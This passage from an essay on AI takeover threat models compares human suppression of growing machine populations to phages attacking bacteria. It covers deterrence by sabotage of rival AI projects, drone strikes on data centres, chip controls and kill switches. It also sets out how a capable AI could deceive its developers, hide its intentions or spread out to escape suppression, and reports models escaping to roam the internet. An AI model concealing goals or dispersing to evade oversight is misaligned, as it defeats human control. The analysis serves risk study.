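Some strategists expect states to attack rivals' AI projects before those projects succeed. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a standoff called mutual assured AI malfunction, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that is close to building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, might lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. Either outcome threatens the survival of a rival state, so the rival has reason to disable the project first. If all states expect this, perhaps none will try to build superintelligence.

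The target in this account is whatever would take over if nobody interfered, even if it is not common. Thingstad and co-workers define a winner the same way. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that only serve consumers, even though the consumer services might run far more copies of an AI. Their argument is therefore closer to kill-the-winner's claim about growth than to its claim about abundance.

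Hendrycks and colleagues think prevention would be fairly easy because the largest data centres are conspicuous and hard to protect. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could still interfere during construction. Possible responses range from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attack, which they think is probably unnecessary. They say AI superpowers are already in this situation, and recommend ways to keep it stable, such as agreeing in advance on what would provoke which response and letting rivals inspect data centres.

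History gives their argument some support. In the nuclear age, they note, the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But neither attack happened, and both countries built nuclear arsenals. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists cases in which states did act, including Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's programme and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. North Korea still got nuclear weapons, so such sabotage may delay a determined state without stopping it.

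Like Hendrycks and colleagues, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* considers such a standoff a possible default. It would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could disrupt it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) doubts that these conditions would last. It accepts that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down, but warns of military escalation. Better surveillance and security might make covert sabotage impossible, which would leave states with only the threat of missile attacks.

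This objection is serious because deterrence by sabotage is attractive mainly while states have options short of war. Hendrycks and colleagues partly anticipate it. They compare better protection for data centres to missile defence, which the superpowers agreed to limit in 1972 for fear of upsetting the nuclear balance, and suggest a similar understanding for AI. That would require rivals to deliberately leave their most valuable projects exposed.

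Robots could provoke an attack even if their owners threatened nobody. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that once AI and robots do most of the work, a larger economy can build more workers and so grow faster than a smaller one. A country or trading bloc with more than half of world output could then outgrow the rest of the world without breaking any international norms. The paper sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to prevent this. One commenter on the paper says that even a small nation with a big enough head start in AI could outgrow the world, provided others neither attacked it nor imposed a very strong trade embargo.

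Unlike a phage, rivals can also copy the winner. Forethought considers this the most convincing objection to the idea that one country would outgrow the rest. Companies would want to sell the new technology abroad, buyers could reverse-engineer it, and the leading country would need a large, coordinated effort to stop it from spreading. A rival has less reason to risk a war over another country's robot factories if it expects to have its own soon. Copying would leave the world with several growing machine populations instead of one.

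### Attacks on data centres in 2026

Two wars have shown how vulnerable data centres are to drones. In March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. In October Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's main internet company. The strikes disrupted email, payments and navigation across the country. The third strike was in Vladimir, according to DCD's *Third strike on Yandex data center in Russia*. Within days, drones also hit Russia's biggest data centre, which belongs to Sberbank, the country's largest bank.

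The Council on Foreign Relations says data centres are in danger partly because they are large and immobile. Unlike bombers, they cannot be moved when threatened. They have averaged about 100,000 square feet, and the ones that train the most advanced AI can be much larger. Planners first imagined a ten-square-mile campus for Stargate UAE, an AI project. Iran has explicitly threatened the project, and its backers are reportedly reconsidering the plan.

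The equipment may be harder to replace than the walls. The Yandex sites housed all three of the company's supercomputers, which run on American chips that sanctions make difficult to buy. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters report, quotes an expert who thinks replacing them could take a long time. However, neither company has said whether its supercomputers were damaged, and Sberbank said its services were running normally.

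These attacks are strong evidence that opponents can reach the places where AI runs, but much weaker evidence that they pick out whoever is growing fastest. According to Reuters, the strikes appeared to target Russia's AI ambitions, but by Sberbank's own estimate Russian models lag up to nine months behind the leaders in the United States and China, and other estimates put the gap at several years. Ukraine said it was responding to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data sites, and the two countries were already attacking each other's refineries, power stations and ports.

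### Slowing growth without destroying anything

Opponents can also make it harder for machines to multiply, for example by voting to restrict new data centres, which destroys nothing and carries little risk of war. In September 2026, the board of Loudoun County in Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centres, voted to pause new data centre applications, according to DCD.

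In the worked example, halving the growth rate doubles the escape threshold, just as doubling the number of machines destroyed per day would. If a shortage of parts stopped growth, even a small attacking force could eventually remove the population. Restricting parts is like cutting the supply of nutrients to a chemostat instead of adding phages.

Advanced chips are the obvious supply to restrict, since only a few places make them and Taiwan is central to their production. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track the chips and prevent smuggling, mainly to keep them from terrorists and other rogue groups. These controls could also limit an AI that escaped its developers, because its copies would need computers to run on. Data centre owners would probably notice if they lost a large share of their computing power, but they might not notice a small loss.

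Restrictions work slowly, however. They don't affect chips that opponents have already sold, and they give other countries a reason to build their own chip factories. Like preventive attacks, they are most useful while the machine population is small.

### Why opponents might leave the machines alone

The people best able to stop a population of machines often own it. A company that has just built its thousandth robot could shut down the production line at little cost. Once the robots produce most of its income, doing so could ruin the company. The benefit B in the earlier formula therefore tends to grow with the population, and owners may become less willing to intervene as the danger increases. Similarly, a temperate phage benefits from leaving a thriving host alive, because the phage is copied each time the host divides.

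Owners also pay for protection and ask governments for help. Since August 2026 a Russian decree has allowed the state to take over the running of poorly protected facilities, and after the October strikes the country's digital ministry was discussing with the military how to defend data centres. Unlike bacteria, which have to evolve their defences, a valuable machine population can have a national army defending it.

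Trade can extend this protection across borders. Forethought expects most manufacturing in an economy run by AI to take place outside the country that leads in AI, because most factories and workers are already elsewhere. In its example, an American AI tells German workers how to build robots in German factories. A government that attacked those robots would harm both Germany and the United States, and perhaps its own suppliers.

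Making a profit does not protect machines from people who get no share of the money. Yandex was so useful to ordinary Russians that strikes on its data centres disrupted much of daily life, and that disruption may have made the data centres better targets for Ukraine. If a machine population greatly enriches one country, that country's enemies could be the most likely to attack the machines and its own government the least likely.

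### Could the machines stay unnoticed?

Unlike bacteria facing phages, a capable AI might plan ways to avoid being suppressed by people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2014 that an AI with goals of its own could cooperate while it was weak and act against people only once they could no longer stop it. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work on the dangers of advanced AI, similarly argued that it would avoid a fight it might lose. If they are right, opponents can infer little from an absence of hostile behaviour, and the population may be beyond their control before they see any reason to attack it.

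The argument covers two kinds of concealment. An AI might hide how many machines it has, or it might leave the machines in plain view but hide what it intends to do with them.

A large number of machines would be hard to hide. Factories and data centres show up in satellite images, electricity use and equipment purchases, just as heat would reveal the tiny replicators that Freitas imagined. The delay before opponents notice matters most if growth is fast. Suppose they notice only when the population reaches 10,000 machines. In the worked example, machines that double every 30 days would already have passed their escape threshold of 4,300, while machines that double every year would still be far below their threshold of 53,000.

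An AI that hid its intentions would not have to limit its growth, because owners would build the machines themselves, governments would protect them, and nobody would have a reason to attack. This would require the AI to have harmful goals, make long-term plans and avoid revealing them while its developers tested it. These are big assumptions, but the difficulty of hiding a factory doesn't make them less plausible.

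Spreading out also gives protection and is simpler than hiding. After the Iranian strikes, Amazon could not restore data that customers had kept only at two of the damaged sites. But customers' software survived because copies existed elsewhere, and most customers were able to resume work in other regions from backups or data they could still reach.

Factories are much harder to duplicate. Splitting one large plant into ten small ones usually raises costs, and all ten may still depend on the same supplier. A widely scattered population of robots could therefore stop growing if it lost the only plant that made an essential part.

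### Would opponents agree to act?

Attacking the machines might not be worthwhile for any single state, even if it would benefit all of them together. In the earlier example, the states together expect to lose 20 if nobody attacks and 15 if somebody does. If ten states would share the loss of 20 equally, each expects to lose 2. A state that attacked alone would lose 15 to avoid losing 2, so each has reason to wait for another to act.

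Hendrycks and colleagues largely avoid this problem because they assume that a rival's superintelligence would threaten each state's survival. Each state would then have reason to attack even without help from the others. A project can therefore expect an attack if any one rival considers it too dangerous, even if the others disagree.

If the machines were spread across many countries, opponents would need most of those countries to cooperate, and one government that sheltered the machines could let the population rebuild. Disagreement over whether to suppress the machines therefore offers little protection to a single large project but a lot to a scattered population.

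Governments may not agree on whom they are fighting. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise at RAND, an American research organisation, in which participants played senior US officials advising the president during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants favoured very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI acting alone. Many also thought that existing capabilities would not be enough, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible if a rogue AI had already spread as widely as in the scenario.

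An exercise cannot show what a real government would do, and the wide spread of the AI agents was a premise of the scenario. But a government could plausibly have trouble working out who was responsible, because that problem does not depend on the details of the technology. A government that wrongly blamed another country might attack it while the machines went on multiplying.

Governments could settle some of these questions before a crisis. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) sets out the technical measures that would let them jointly halt dangerous AI development and use. Hendrycks and colleagues are sceptical of voluntary pauses, because armed forces want some of the abilities a pause would forbid, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. But they think inspections could help, including inspections by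 AI systems that would check a data centre without revealing its secrets. A coordinated halt would probably need something like these inspections.

### Software copies, robots and factories

The table compares three kinds of population. They depend on one another, since software needs data centres and robots need both software and factories.

| Population | How fast it could grow | Who could act against it | When they would have the best chance |
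|---|---|---|---|
| Software copies | Millions of copies soon after training, if enough chips are available | Developers, cloud companies and states | Before copies reach computers that the developer does not control |
| Robots | Doubling in about a year at first, perhaps in weeks or days later | Owners, parts suppliers, police and armed forces | While all of them depend on a few factories |
| Factories and data centres | A year or two to build a typical factory | Planning authorities, equipment suppliers and rival states | Before they are finished |

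Opponents have the least time to respond when the machines are software. In 2026, OpenAI's most powerful models hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and roamed the internet unchecked for four days, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. These models were not a growing population, but in four days a population that doubled daily would become 16 times as large, and one that doubled every six hours would become about 65,000 times as large if it could get enough chips.

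Developers are best placed to respond at this stage. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that AI companies are already building emergency stops, but researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, expects the robustness of rogue deployments to "increase substantially in the coming months" (quoted in Vermes, *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*).

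If a dangerous AI had already spread around the world, states would have few good options. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three drastic measures that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice, including shutting down the whole internet and using specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue one. None looked reliable. A shutdown would severely disrupt society and probably miss part of its target. The hunting programs remain speculative and might escape control, like the self-copying predator machines discussed earlier.

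Vermeer concludes that preventing a crisis matters most, and that planning and coordination have to happen before one begins. The study deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, so its pessimistic conclusions apply to an AI that is already everywhere. Local measures might be enough against an AI that still depends on a few known sites.

Opponents would have more time to respond to robots than to software because each robot has to be built in a factory from materials and parts. But robots would be harder to remove once they were numerous. Cutting power to a data centre can stop thousands of copies of a program at once, while a robot with a charged battery keeps working after its factory closes. Its owner could still disable it remotely if it responded to the command. Otherwise someone would have to find it, and robots that could repair each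 other might last for years even if no new ones were built.
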